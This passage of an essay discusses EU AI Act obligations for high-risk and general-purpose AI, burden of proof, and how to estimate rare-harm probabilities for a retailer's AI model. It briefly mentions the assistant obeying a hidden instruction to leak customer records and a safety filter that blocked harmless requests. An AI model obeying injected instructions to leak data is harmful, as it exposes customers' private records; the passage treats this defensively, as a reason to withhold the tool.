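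A vague description of an AI system can change its risk classification. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, quoted by Smith (2026) in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*, a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if its documents present it as broadly applicable and don't consistently exclude those uses. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks this may set a high bar for companies that advertise their products for recruitment or public-sector decisions, because a clause in the terms of service may not be enough to exclude high-risk uses.

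Under the draft guidelines, a provider that sells a general-purpose system must either rule out the dangerous uses or accept the stricter rules. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) adds that misuse doesn't become part of a system's intended purpose just because it was foreseeable.

The provider of a high-risk system has a heavier burden. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to assess the risks of intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, reduce them by design as far as technically feasible, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. The provider must also test the system against probability thresholds chosen beforehand. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, the same two quantities as in the decision rule, but Article 9 doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Article 9 is stricter than the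 rule in that a provider must look for feasible reductions even if the benefits already exceed the risk.

A company can take on these duties by using a product for something new, a problem that CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) also raises. Suppose the retailer bought its assistant ready-made and its personnel department then used it to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, the retailer would become the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider would have to share documents and known failure modes and allow technical access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. If it had, the retailer might have to prove the safety of a system it can't properly inspect. Article 25 also gives the retailer some help, since a supplier whose model is part of a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and access it will provide.

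A model falls under the rules because of its generality. The definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* covers models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks, however the developer sells them. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), smaller versions of a general-purpose model count as general-purpose too. The retailer wouldn't become a model provider just by fine-tuning a rented model on old chats. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* gives an indicative threshold for becoming one, which is fine-tuning with one third of the computing used to train the original model.

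The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", and here the developer bears the burden of proof. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is an exception. If it can't demonstrate this, the model counts as having systemic risk. Before fining a developer, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and give the developer a chance to respond, according to EUR-Lex.

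These rules leave a gap for ordinary products. They make the developer of a very large model accountable for its most serious risks, but they don't require anyone to prove that the model is harmless when combined with the retailer's order tools. Other laws, such as those on data protection, still apply.

Even the high-risk rules don't take effect until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers postponed them partly because the technical standards weren't ready, and only one had appeared by October 2026.

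### When nobody knows the probability

The decision rule works well for $5 failures, because the retailer sees tens of thousands of them a year, but it is much less reliable for rare harms. By the same 3/n calculation as for sandbox tests, about 214 retailers would have to go a year without a $10 million harm to show, with 95% confidence, that its yearly probability is below 1.4%. A trade association could plausibly collect records from that many retailers, but the $10 billion harm would require about 214,000. Retailers that use the same model also aren't independent trials, since one newly discovered attack could affect all of them in the same week.

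The retailer might instead estimate a small probability by multiplying larger ones. Suppose a $10 billion harm can happen only if three safeguards fail together, and each fails in one year out of 50. If the failures are independent, the probability is 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/50, or 0.8 in 100,000. This is below the threshold of 1.4 in 100,000, so the retailer should keep the general model. But if a single cause can defeat all three safeguards, the probability could be as high as 1 in 50, which is 2,500 times greater. The decision depends on whether the failures are independent, which the retailer has no good way to test.

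Sienicki and Sienicki face this problem on a much larger scale in their analysis of how AI could contribute to human extinction. They trace the steps that would lead to disaster and ask for separate evidence about each, but decline to estimate a probability. They note that neither AI capability nor people's ability to control it has an agreed measure. Blocking an essential step on one route to disaster can reduce the risk from that route even if nobody knows how likely the other steps are.

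The retailer can use the same method by making sure its assistant has no tool that could send customer records, even though it can't say how often the assistant would obey a hidden instruction to leak them.

However, an unknown probability of harm isn't enough reason to remove an ability. Anyone can imagine almost anything causing $10 billion in harm, including a narrow model or a human support team, and a company that took every such story seriously could never deploy anything. The worry deserves weight when someone can describe a specific route to the harm and give some evidence that each step is feasible.

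A reasonable default would therefore depend on the harm. If the plausible losses are frequent enough to count and small enough for the deployer to compensate, the deployer should use the calculation to decide whether to keep surplus capability. If an ability has a credible route to a harm nobody could compensate, and the break-even probability is too low to measure, whoever wants to keep the ability should have to show that the route is closed. Until then, the developer or deployer should withhold the ability, or at least the permissions that make it dangerous, from anyone without a demonstrated need.

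The burden of proof should fall on whoever can gather the evidence, which usually means the developer for abilities inside the model and the deployer for tools and data. A default like this will sometimes withhold something harmless, as Anthropic's first biology filter did, so it needs a way to correct mistakes. One possible approach is in the AI Act, under which a developer whose model the Commission has designated as having systemic risk can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons.
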